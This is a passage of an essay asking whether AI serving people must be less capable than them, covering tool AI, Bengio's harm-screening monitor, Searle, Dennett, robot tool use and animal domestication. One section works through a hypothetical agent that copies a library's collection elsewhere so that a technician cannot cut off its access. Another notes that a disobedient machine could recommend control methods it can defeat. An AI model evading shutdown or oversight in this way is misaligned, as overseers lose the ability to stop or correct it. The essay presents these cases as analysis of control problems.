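In 1951 Turing considered what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as supposing that people might keep such machines "in a subservient position", for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that we should still feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing saw no contradiction in people being able to switch off a machine that thinks better than they do.

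In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, expected that people could use a sufficiently good machine to design an even better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

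Unlike proponents of the subordination argument, Good assumes that machines will be far superior to us in ability, and he treats their service to us as something people must still arrange.

Good (1966) gives the better-known version. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, leaving human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often omit the proviso. Omitting it hides the fact that the promise depends on the machine's behaviour. Even so, Good's paper opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent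 machine early.

Good's proviso relies on the machine to explain truthfully how to control it, but a machine that does so is already obedient in the way that matters most. A disobedient machine could recommend a method that it knows how to defeat, so people would need to check the explanation for themselves. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, just as Ashby's chess designer could recognise a checkmate that he couldn't have planned. But a method of control has to work when the machine resists, and people can't safely test that on a machine cleverer than they are. They could test the method on weaker machines and hope that it also works on cleverer ones.

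### Karnofsky's alternative to an obedient agent

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a way round the difficulty in 2012. He thought the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that wanted to ensure that very intelligent AI would be friendly to people, had neglected the distinction between a tool and an agent. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which he calls "far more intelligent than I am when it comes to planning routes". Google Maps has no "utility", meaning a score for states of the world that it tries to maximise. It works out a route and displays it, and the driver can follow or ignore it.

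Karnofsky's proposal grants that the tool is better than its user at the task. It relies on the user's control instead, because a program that only displays information leaves every action to a person. He sketched how a much more capable program of this kind might work, in roughly these steps:

1. It turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes.
2. It goes through the actions that are open to the user.
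3. It predicts what each action would lead to and scores the result.
4. It keeps the action with the highest score.
5. It reports that action to the user, with an explanation of the likely consequences.

A programmer can turn this tool into an agent by changing the last step, so that the program carries out the action instead of reporting it, and then runs again on the new situation. The first four steps, which contain all the intelligence, stay the same.

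Turning a tool into an agent often requires no change to the program. Suppose a supermarket uses software that recommends how much of each product to order. At first the manager reads each recommendation and places the order herself. The 200 recommendations a day take her an hour and forty minutes, and she changes only about one of them, so she begins to approve the whole list without reading it. Later a colleague writes a short script that sends the list straight to the suppliers. Tomorrow's recommendations depend on the stock that today's orders bring in, so the software now steers the shop's stock towards a target and corrects its own errors. Because nobody approves the orders, the software and the script together are an agent.

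Each of these changes was reasonable. The manager saves 100 minutes a day and puts up with one poor order, which is worthwhile if the result is too much yoghurt, but not if a single wrong order could ruin the shop. She gave up control when she stopped reading the list, before her colleague wrote the script. A human was still approving every order then, so someone who checked only for human involvement might have concluded that the software was still a tool.

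### Objections to tool AI

In its reply to Karnofsky, the Singularity Institute observed that most ordinary software never makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Engineers leave people out of such decisions when consulting them is slow and adds little. People notice the small share of software that gives them suggestions, so they overestimate how natural it is for programs to advise.

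The reply also argued that a very capable adviser would be harder to make safe than it sounds, because its programmers have to decide what counts as good advice. Suppose they score it by how accurate its forecasts turn out to be after the user has heard them. It might tell a shopkeeper that her shop will fail, and the shop might then fail because she gives up. If they score it by how well things turn out for her, it might score higher by telling her something false that gets her to act sensibly. If they score it by her satisfaction, flattering her would raise its score. An adviser affects the world through the person who listens to it, so its programmers face much the same problem as an agent's programmers in specifying what they really want.

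A machine may also give advice that nobody can assess. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it may be a tree of billions of positions. A more capable program might propose a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, even though no biologist can work out whether it will. The user can reject the advice but, like the driver with his mechanic, has no good basis for deciding.

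These objections weaken Karnofsky's proposal less than they might seem to. A laboratory that receives the DNA sequence can make the protein and test it in cells and then in animals before any patient gets it. An adviser therefore gives people the time that Wiener said they lacked with machines that act at once, and this time helps even people who can't follow the adviser's reasoning. The time is less useful when the advice concerns something that can be tried only once, such as whether to go to war.

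Later critics of tool AI put more weight on competition. People would rather have a car that drives them to the airport than a map that tells them how to get there, and a firm whose software acts on its own will be faster than a rival whose staff approve every step. An agent may also become more capable than an adviser, since it can choose which experiments to run and what information to look for, and learn from the results. This resembles the treatise in *Erewhon*, where no owner can afford to do without the best engines. The argument is a prediction about what people will build if no one stops them. Governments keep some profitable products off the market, such as medicines that have not passed trials, so the prediction could fail if enough governments chose to restrict agents.

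The engineer Eric Drexler offered a compromise in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could exceed human ability across the whole range of tasks without being a single agent with plans for the world. It could be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services might act as well as advise. On this view, they remain manageable because each service has nothing further to pursue once its task is done.

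Drexler's proposal is more realistic than a ban on action because it lets people have much of what they want from agents. But customers can combine services. The supermarket's software also performed a bounded task, producing one list of recommendations at a time, and the script turned that series of tasks into the continuing pursuit of a target. Whoever sells or combines the services has to keep the limits in place, perhaps for years, while customers ask for fewer limits.

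### Current proposals

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives the term "Tool AI" a looser meaning. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He counts even an extremely capable system as a tool, as long as it does not combine all three at a superhuman level and people can control it to a degree that matches its capability. He thinks a system with all three would be "inherently uncontrollable", a second species alongside ours that would eventually replace it.

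Aguirre wants governments to enforce the difference. He proposes hard caps on the computation used to train a system and to run it. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also be strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken care. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. But he allows that humanity may one day choose to build more independent systems, once it knows how to do so safely.

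The supermarket example shows a weakness in this plan. Of Aguirre's three properties, autonomy is probably the easiest to add. If a system is already general and very intelligent, users may be able to make it autonomous with a short program. A regulator would therefore have to watch how people use such systems as well as how companies make them. The cap on computation helps because it limits a system's intelligence whether or not the system acts by itself. A cap on the computation used to run a system also limits its speed, which gives a supervisor more time to react. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation, so governments would have to lower the caps from time to time to maintain the same protection.

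Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in AI, has proposed removing agency from the system. He and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" in February 2025, and a few months later he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. The system would be trained to explain the world, whereas current language models are trained partly to imitate and please people. This is meant to avoid the flattering adviser, because the system would gain nothing from how the listener reacts.

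Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI to screen the actions of other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the agent could go ahead only if that probability was below some threshold.

In this arrangement a computer again carries out advice automatically, because nobody has time to read every estimate. But the Scientist AI can only block actions, which limits the damage a mistaken estimate could do. It could still fail to stop a harmful action, or block an urgent one, such as an instruction to close a gas valve. It also has to predict the results of the agent's actions at least as well as the agent does. Bengio's plan therefore needs a very capable servant, probably more capable than its human users in many areas. The plan could not work if servants had to be less able than those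 they serve.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He means AI that has abilities far beyond ours and always serves people. He prefers systems for particular areas, such as medicine and clean energy, to a single system with unlimited scope and high autonomy. These limits resemble Drexler's and Aguirre's, but Suleyman calls his goal "superintelligence", the word Aguirre uses for what he wants to prevent.

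Suleyman would have no reason to add "humanist" if "superintelligence" already implied service. He proposes a goal and some features that might help to reach it, but a company can adopt the goal without knowing how to guarantee it. A system that always serves people would have to do so in situations its designers didn't foresee, including ones where two people want incompatible things. Wiener's warning about the purpose we "really desire" applies to Microsoft as much as to the bottle manufacturer.

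Good, Bengio and Suleyman all hope for machines that serve people and surpass them. Aguirre would allow this too, within limits. They disagree about which designs would keep such machines under control, but none of them assumes that a machine will stay under control just because people made it for their own ends.

All of these plans would also leave people with work to do. Someone has to choose Bengio's threshold, revise Aguirre's caps and notice when a service has outgrown its limits. The Marginalian (2019) quotes a passage from *God and Golem, Inc.* in which Wiener denies that the future will be "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us. He expected the future to demand more of our honesty and intelligence.

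### "Tool" as a rule about responsibility

People sometimes call AI a tool to mean that people should answer for what it does, without predicting what it will be able to do. J. Storrs Hall, who has written on machine ethics, stated the traditional view in 2001. He wrote that machines had made things easier to do but "did not change responsibility for doing them", and that people have always been the only moral agents. The philosopher David Gunkel, who quotes him, thinks this seems like common sense because it fits the usual answer to the question of what technology is. Hall's sentence describes the past, as do Butler's premises about machines, so it can't show by itself that responsibility will always work this way, though one can recommend that it should.

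The computer scientist Joanna Bryson recommended keeping robots as servants in a 2010 chapter with the deliberately startling title *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argued that people own robots completely and determine their goals and behaviour, directly or indirectly, so we should not describe robots as persons or make them legally or morally responsible for what they do. Designers could build robots that seem to deserve moral concern, or that owners are tempted to blame, and she advises against it. That advice would be pointless if machines were bound to remain servants whatever anyone did.

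In 2023 Advait Sarkar, a researcher who studies how people work with computers, gave another reason for calling AI a tool or an instrument rather than a "collaborator". He argued that "collaborator" gives the software credit that belongs to the people whose labour went into it, many of them poorly paid workers in poorer countries, and hides how companies profit from their work. He thinks "tool" and "instrument" are more accurate and fairer.

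This use of "tool" has considerable merit. If a company's software gives a customer false information about a refund, the company should not escape responsibility by blaming the software. Samuel had something similar in mind when he complained that Wiener's followers blamed computers for human failings.

But the rule doesn't require machines to be less capable than people. In many countries an employer is liable for mistakes that employees make at work. A hospital can be liable for a surgeon's error even though its managers could not have performed the operation. This liability doesn't depend on the surgeon being a tool or the managers being cleverer. The law could hold the owners of highly capable machines liable in the same way.

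The word "tool" also doesn't determine which people are responsible. If the supermarket's software orders so much food that a supplier collapses, one could blame the company that wrote it, the manager who stopped reading the list, or the colleague who connected it to the suppliers. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen the result. Calling the software a tool rules out blaming it, but a court would still have to choose among the people or decide that all of them must pay.

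Critics of the tool description also object that it hides how AI changes work. A saw helps a carpenter cut wood, but she still has to measure, guide the blade and join the pieces. A chatbot that writes a report on request does most of the work a report writer would have done. Calling the chatbot a tool implies that the writer keeps her job and does it better, which may be wrong if her employer then needs fewer writers.

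The contrast is less sharp than the example suggests. Saws can displace labour too, as sawmills did when they replaced men who cut planks by hand, and a chatbot that comments on a writer's draft leaves most of the writing to her. Whether a machine replaces people or helps them depends largely on who uses it and for what. When a publisher replaces its translators with translation software, the software is still a tool, but the publisher is the one using it. Someone who tells the translators that AI is only a tool may be right about who is responsible for the decision, but that doesn't show whether the software translates better than they do.

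## Whether purposes given by people limit what a machine can do

People who call AI a tool sometimes mean that a machine has only derived purposes, meaning those its makers and users give it. A calculator, for example, is for doing sums only because people want sums done. People seem to have original purposes, which nobody gave them. Philosophers have argued since about 1980 over whether a machine could have an original purpose too, and some conclude that without one it can never rival people.

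### Borrowed meanings

The debate began with intentionality, the philosophical term for the property that makes a thought of a horse a thought about a horse. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back good answers, although he doesn't understand Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his view, thoughts have original intentionality, while words on paper and the states of a computer have only derived intentionality, because they are about something only as long as people use them that way.

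COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises a later version of the argument. A computer can add 2 and 2 and print 4, but Searle thinks the output has no significance until a person interprets it.

Even if he is right, the answer is still 4, and the computer still gets it faster than its owner would. Many computers also have effects that need no interpreter. For example, an autopilot sends signals to a plane's control surfaces, and the plane climbs whether or not anyone thinks those signals are about altitude.

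### Whether a machine needs a motive to be dangerous

Searle applied his view to the future of AI in 2014, when he reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book warning that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy us. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes Searle's conclusion that computers rising up by themselves are not a real danger, since they have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". A post on the Oxford University Press blog quotes his reasoning that if we fear a malicious machine, its malice has to be real, which is impossible without consciousness.

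In the same passage, Searle allows that a computer with no consciousness may fly planes, drive cars and win at chess. He is the best-known defender of the view that machines have only the meanings people give them, yet he does not infer from it that machines must perform worse than people.

The inference Searle does draw, about danger, assumes that a machine could harm us only out of malice. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory ruins its owner without malice. Similarly, a driverless car that feels nothing can still hit a pedestrian it mistakes for a shadow. The blog post accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and still rejects Searle's conclusion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) made a similar complaint in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), which objects that Searle's review scarcely engages with Bostrom's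 ideas.

Searle's point has some value. If machines feel nothing, they can't resent their position, and resentment is one reason human slaves have rebelled.

### A robot to guard a sleeper

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that even people have original intentionality. He began with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Panama once issued coins struck from the same stock, which such a machine can't distinguish from quarters. If its owner ships the machine to Panama, it still enters the same internal state when someone inserts either coin, but the Panamanian coin now counts as good and the quarter as false. The state's meaning depends on what the owner has chosen the machine to detect. Searle could agree with all of this, since the machine is an artifact.

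Dennett then supposes that you want to see the year 2401, and that the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule. The capsule needs power and protection for about four hundred years. You could build it a fixed shelter, but somebody might decide to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and move out of the way. Other people may have had the same idea, so your robot may have to compete with theirs for supplies or form alliances with those robots.

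You will be unconscious, so you can't give the robot orders. It must work out intermediate goals from its own assessment of the situation. Some of these may take a century to reach, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you.

The robot's purpose comes entirely from you, because you built it only to keep you alive. Yet no human guardian could do its job, if only because none would live long enough. The robot would serve your purpose while being more capable than people at this job, and nobody would be controlling it for most of the time it operated.

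The biologist Richard Dawkins described animals, including us, as survival machines that natural selection built to carry genes into the future. Dennett concludes that if the robot has only derived purposes because something else's survival explains its design, then so do we. He suggested this in his essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality". In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the suggestion as too radical, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

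One could reply to Dennett that the sleeper in his example has purposes to lend to a robot, whereas genes have none and natural selection has no foresight, as he himself stresses. People's purposes would then be original precisely because nobody gave them to us. This seems a reasonable use of "original", but the word then describes where a purpose came from, which settles little about what its holder can do. For example, selection shaped people's desires because those desires led to children, yet people who use contraception satisfy them without having children.

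Fred Dretske took a middle position, telling Dennett that an artifact could not have original intentionality when it was first made but could acquire it by learning. Language models might then have original intentionality, since they learn nearly everything they can do, although the vending machine does not. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske would need a sharp line between while a state is still getting its meaning and after the meaning is fixed, and that any such line would be arbitrary.

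### Goals on the way to a goal

In an August 2026 article, Riemer and Peter apply the idea of derived purpose to AI agents, which in their view act only on goals that we give them. This is plausible as a claim about where an agent's assignment comes from, and Samuel said much the same of his own machines when he denied that they had a will. But an agent that plans must also adopt goals that nobody gave it. It adopts these instrumental goals because they help it reach another goal.

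Suppose a library asks an agent to transcribe as many old letters as it can in 24 hours. There are 12,000 letters on the library's server, and the agent can transcribe 500 an hour, so it has just enough time. But there is some probability *p* that a technician will cut off its access after eight hours because the traffic is slowing down the catalogue. By then it will have finished 4,000 letters. If it simply gets on with the work, the number it can expect to finish is

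12,000 − 8,000*p*

It could instead spend the first hour copying the whole collection to another computer. That leaves 23 hours, enough for 11,500 letters whatever the technician does. Copying is the better plan if 8,000*p* is more than 500, that is, if *p* is above 6.25 per cent. If the chance of losing access is 20 per cent, the agent can expect 10,400 letters without the copy and 11,500 with it.

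Nobody told the agent to protect its access to the letters. It doesn't have to fear the technician or want independence to do so. It only has to compare two numbers. The same comparison would favour keeping a password or staying switched on whenever losing the password or being switched off would interrupt the task. So the copy serves the library's goal but also defeats the technician's attempt to stop the work.

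An agent won't adopt such a plan if it never considers it or can't carry it out. The library could also change the calculation by forbidding copying, or by crediting the agent with the unfinished letters whenever a technician cuts it off. With that credit, working would be worth 12,000 letters whether or not the agent was cut off, and copying would only waste an hour. But the credit has to be exact, because if it were slightly too large, the agent would do best by getting itself cut off. People have to observe agents in use to find out how often they behave like this.

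Riemer and Peter's point therefore does little to show that agents will stay under control, because people hand over a goal without working out everything that follows from it. It also has no bearing on ability, because who chose a program's goal and how well the program pursues it are separate facts. DeepMind chose AlphaGo Zero's goal, winning at Go, and nobody at DeepMind could pursue it nearly as well.

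### Things that maintain themselves

Dennett's comparison of people with robots leaves out a difference Kant noticed between a tree and a watch, which is that the tree produces itself. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they produce themselves.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, explain how self-manufacture is supposed to produce goals. Blood vessels direct nutrients around the body and hardly change while they do it, but over a longer period the body needs those nutrients to rebuild them. When all the structures in a system depend on one another in this way, the system maintains itself. If it also regulates its own boundary, as a cell does, it can respond to its surroundings in ways that help it to continue, and some things are then good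 or bad for it. Sugar is good for a bacterium whatever anybody else wants, even if the bacterium isn't conscious, whereas nothing is good or bad for a program in this sense.

This account is a decent answer to Dennett because it bases purpose on what the organism needs now rather than on what benefited its genes in the past. But bacteria have purposes of this kind and can do almost none of the work people pay for, and a machine could lack such purposes and still do everything an accountant does.

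Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that none of its actions arise from an internal history. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model's weights are such a history, because they record its training. This is correct, since two models with different training will answer the same prompt differently. But it doesn't affect the main contrast, because the weights do nothing to keep the computer running, which depends on engineers and power stations.

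Part of the disagreement is about how to define general intelligence. Roli and colleagues adopt a list of requirements that includes setting one's own goals. If those goals must matter to the system because it maintains itself, then present machines lack general intelligence by definition, however well they perform.

Choosing goals well could be considered an important ability in itself, but judging whether someone chose well requires a standard, such as whether a health ministry's priorities save many lives. Once there is a standard, setting priorities is a task like any other, and people can test a machine on it. If there is no standard, having one's own goals may still matter a great deal, but no one can be better or worse at it.

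### Engine blocks and coconuts

Roli and colleagues have a more interesting argument, which is about performance. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for something that an object offers to a creature with a goal. An engine block is meant to drive a car. It can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold bottles of wine, and one can crack a coconut on its corner. The argument then goes roughly like this:

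1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on goals and circumstances that keep changing.
2. One use does not follow logically from another. You can know that an engine block makes a good paperweight and have no idea that it cracks coconuts.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from the categories it starts with.
4. It therefore can't find a use unless that use is already in those categories or follows from them.
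5. It also can't tell which properties are relevant, because relevance depends on wanting something, and an algorithm wants nothing.

They conclude that "Algorithms cannot jury-rig", meaning that algorithms can't improvise a solution from whatever is available, and that AI running on ordinary computers will never be fully general. They allow that it might still become powerful and have "quite impressive and general abilities".

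They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with nothing but an engine block. It might move about at random, bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it would have no way to know that these properties matter and that the block's sliding to the left does not. If the solution takes several steps, the robot also can't tell after each one whether it is getting closer.

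They are right that blind search is hopeless here, as it was for Ashby's equation. With 50 things to try at each of six steps, a robot that tested one complete sequence a second would need nearly 500 years to try them all. If general knowledge about objects let it discard all but five options at each step, it could try all the remaining sequences in less than four and a half hours. So the robot needs a good sense of what is worth trying, but it remains to be shown that only a creature with wants can have one.

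Roli and colleagues weaken the fourth step themselves. They accept that a program could find the coconut use if it had three facts: engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, hard corners break brittle things, and coconuts are brittle. They say this would not count as discovery, because the answer was implicit in the facts. But none of the facts is about cracking coconuts on engine blocks, and a person who thought of it would probably rely on the same three. If every use that a machine finds was "implicitly" there beforehand, no performance could count against the argument, which is the same defect that Descartes's word "eminently" had.

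They also expected the objection that learning systems don't have fixed categories, and answered that such systems detect correlations only among variables their designers defined, and improve only by a measure their designers chose. For a language model, the variables are pieces of text. Any use that a person can describe in words can be written as a sequence of those pieces, so being confined to them rules out very little. The difficulty is picking the good ideas out of an enormous number of bad ones, which is the problem of selection that Ashby described.

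### Robots that look for substitutes

Researchers have since built robots that can do part of what the coconut robot supposedly could not. Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, started with a robot arm that could pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. They then took the stick away and offered the arm crowbars, canes, a selfie stick and a curtain hanger.

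The system first uses GPT-5.2, a model that can interpret pictures, to suggest which features of the original tool might matter. It then changes a digital model of the stick one feature at a time, such as its length, its weight or the angle of its blade, and tests each version in a simulation. A feature matters if changing it affects whether the puck arrives. Finally, the system looks for real objects whose features fall within the range that worked. It found 90 per cent of the suitable tools for pulling, 40 per cent for scooping sweets out of a bowl, and 67 per cent for giving a walking robot something to stand on to reach a shelf. GPT-5.2 alone, choosing from a picture, found 20 per cent for pulling and none for the other two tasks.

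This answers fairly directly how a robot could know that "hard and sharp" matters. A model trained on what people have written and photographed suggests the properties, and experiments rule out the irrelevant ones. The method still has a limit of the kind that Roli and colleagues predicted, because no later stage can supply a feature that the model never suggests. GPT-5.2 missed about 4 per cent of the relevant features, though people overlook things as well.

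Repeated failure can be useful too. *A²-VLA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had to lift a ring with an unfamiliar hook. In simulation, the first part of the hook it tried didn't enter the ring. On the next attempt, the hook tilted forward and the ring slid off. The system then used a flatter part and kept it level, and the ring stayed on. It used each failure to choose its next attempt. On three tasks with real robots, the method raised the success rate by 30.7 percentage points over the control model it was built on. *VLMgineer* (2025) reports a system that designs a new tool when a job is beyond the robot's reach, refines the tool's shape by simulated evolution, and plans how to use it.

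In the experiments with substitute and unfamiliar tools, people chose the job and had already shown the robot how to do it with another tool. This made the robot's task easier than seeing that an engine block could open a coconut when nobody has opened one that way.

Language models do much worse on a written test of unusual uses. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models about 14,000 household problems, each with a list of the objects in the room and the properties of their parts. One of their examples of an unusual use is opening a sealed box with the sharp tip of a key. On average, the models chose the right object 51 per cent of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 18 per cent on the stricter measure, below the 26 per cent scored by Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. All the models did better on common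 substitutions than on rare ones.

These scores are evidence against the claim that current models improvise well, but they don't support the argument from affordances. The test supplied the relevant properties, and Roli and colleagues say a program can deduce answers of that kind, so the models' failure must have some other cause. The scores also compare the models with an answer key, not with people. GPT-5.2 wrote the key, including tens of thousands of unconventional uses, so either an algorithm can produce such uses or the key is unreliable about them.

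A fairer test would put people and robots in the same unfamiliar room, with a problem that takes several improvised steps, and count how often each group solves it. Roli and colleagues might not accept the result. They admit it may be impossible to tell a good imitation of agency from real agency by observation, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more about organisms, such as how organisms repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to prefer the theory, but it is not a reason to expect the imitation to perform worse.

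### Whether a computer would have to model the brain

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the bolder claim that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a website that lists philosophers' work, two of their reasons are that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that a computer can run. When the first edition appeared, the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quoted Smith as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

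The chapter titles of the second edition contain definite predictions, including that machines will not master human language or social interaction. Whether language models have already refuted the prediction about language depends on what "master" means. They hold long conversations on nearly any subject, which is more than Descartes thought possible, but someone could always set a higher standard for mastery. The prediction would be easier to test if it specified a task, such as interpreting between two patients and a doctor for a day, and an error limit that a competent person would meet.

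In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) responds to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He argues that they show at most that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible, and that they don't rule out another kind of theory.

One can also accept that no computer will ever model a brain accurately and still reject the conclusion. AlphaGo Zero plays Go without a model of a player's nervous system, just as a crane lifts loads without a model of an arm. To make a machine do what people do, an engineer only has to match the results, and many tasks can be done in more than one way. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that there is no other way to achieve general intelligence, which is much harder than showing that brains are too complicated to simulate.

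Their argument also doesn't support the idea that serving people limits machines, because if it were sound, it would apply equally to a computer that nobody had built for any purpose and that served no one.

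## What domesticated animals show about selection for service

People have bred animals for service for thousands of years. If service limited ability, horses and dogs should show that limit. Anyone who calls a steam engine a more economical horse has little reason to object to this test.

One horsepower is about 746 watts, though James Watt set the figure generously and an ordinary horse probably averages less over a working day. A fit labourer can keep up about 75 watts, so a horse does the work of perhaps seven to ten people. Dogs surpass us by far more at smelling. In 2006 researchers in Florida reported that two trained dogs could detect amyl acetate, a chemical that smells of bananas, at one or two parts per trillion. People generally need thousands of times as much. (Dogs don't win with every chemical, and people seem to be at least as sensitive to a few plant smells.)

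Breeding explains only part of this. Wolves have keen noses too, and wild horses could outpull a person before anyone harnessed one. People took these animals into service because the animals already surpassed them at something useful. Breeding has also pushed some abilities much further. An average American dairy cow gave about 2,400 kilograms of milk in 1950 and now gives over 10,000 a year, partly because of better feed and partly because farmers bred from the cows that gave the most.

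### The breeder's equation

Biologists estimate how fast this kind of artificial selection works with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the animals a breeder picks as parents exceed the population average. Heritability, a number between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. It is below 1 because some of the chosen parents did well through good food or luck, which they can't pass on. The response is how much the average changes in one generation.

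Suppose the sheep in a flock average 100 units of wool, and the farmer breeds only from sheep that average 110. The selection differential is 10. If heritability is 0.3, the response is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the next generation averages 103. If the selection differential and heritability stayed the same, the flock would average 130 after ten generations. In practice, useful variation may run low, or the animals may reach a physical limit.

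Breeders can select for a trait without having it themselves. Farmers breed sheep for more wool and cows for more milk, and their own ability to produce either makes no difference. Butler argued much the same about engines when he treated usefulness as a form of selection.

The breeder's judgement matters because it affects the selection differential. If the farmer judges wool by eye, and the correlation between his guesses and the true weight is only 0.5, equally strict selection gives a differential of 5 instead of 10 and a response of 1.5 instead of 3. Poor judgement slows improvement but doesn't stop it at any particular level, including the farmer's own.

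### Whether service makes animals stupid

Aristotle thought tame animals had a better nature than wild ones. A modern defender of the subordination argument might instead claim that animals lose intelligence when they are bred for service. Researchers have reported that domestic pigs, dogs, horses, sheep and several other species have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives.

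The evidence that domestication reduces brain size is weaker than the number of species suggests. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) found good support for a reduction only in pigs. Other biologists objected that there was plenty of evidence across domesticated animals. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the comparisons had problems. The study of horses had used Przewalski's horse as the wild relative, but Przewalski's horses descend from early domestic horses that escaped. Another study used wild sheep from a species that had separated from the domestic sheep's closest wild relatives more than a million years ago. Dogs of average size show no significant difference from modern wolves. Even the result for pigs is uncertain, since wild boar and domestic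 pigs have interbred for a long time.

Brain size is also only a rough guide to what an animal can do. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review of farmed fur animals, concludes that the cognitive capacities of domesticated animals differ only marginally from those of their ancestors.

If the reductions are nevertheless real, the usual explanation is that life with people demands less thought, because farmers supply food and keep predators away. A pig that solves problems gains little from it and may be a nuisance. AI developers, by contrast, keep the models that solve more problems. So if selection for service made pigs less intelligent, it did so because of what farmers wanted from them, and the same process should make AI systems more intelligent.

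### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment to find out what selecting for tameness alone would do. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. His team reached into each fox's cage and bred the foxes that showed the least fear. According to *Human Social Evolution*, a 2020 review, they bred about the tamest 10 per cent of each generation.

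Within about ten generations, some of the foxes were seeking out human attention. Their bodies also seemed to change. Lord and colleagues report that 12 per cent of the selected foxes had white patches and 9 per cent had curled tails, against 1 per cent of unselected foxes for each trait. The famous floppy ears were much rarer, lasting past three weeks in only 0.23 per cent of selected foxes and 0.17 per cent of unselected ones. *Being a Dog*, a review of dog domestication, adds that the tame foxes had far less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood.

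Many people thought the experiment repeated domestication from the beginning. In 2019 Lord and colleagues objected that the foxes had not been wild. Farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had opened the first successful fox farm in 1887, and a promoter of the trade shipped 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Photographs from 1922 show him feeding and holding foxes that look quite tame. The DNA that 24 of the experimental foxes inherited through their mothers all traced back to Canada. In their view, Belyaev concentrated a friendliness that the foxes already had. Lyudmila Trut, who has worked on the experiment since it began, disputes this in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, though she accepts that a small minority of the farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive.

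The criticism casts doubt on the claim that tameness brings floppy ears and white patches. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) added to the doubt by noting that such traits also appeared in a line of foxes the Russians bred for aggression. But nobody denies that the foxes bred for tameness became tamer, or that the difference is partly inherited.

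The selected foxes' brains did not shrink, so breeders can apparently make an animal more docile without making it less intelligent. Belyaev also tried to domesticate wild river otters, but few of them bred in captivity, and he gave up. Farm animals are the species with which domestication worked, so they are a biased sample for judging whether selection reliably produces willing servants.

### Whether competition will breed selfish machines

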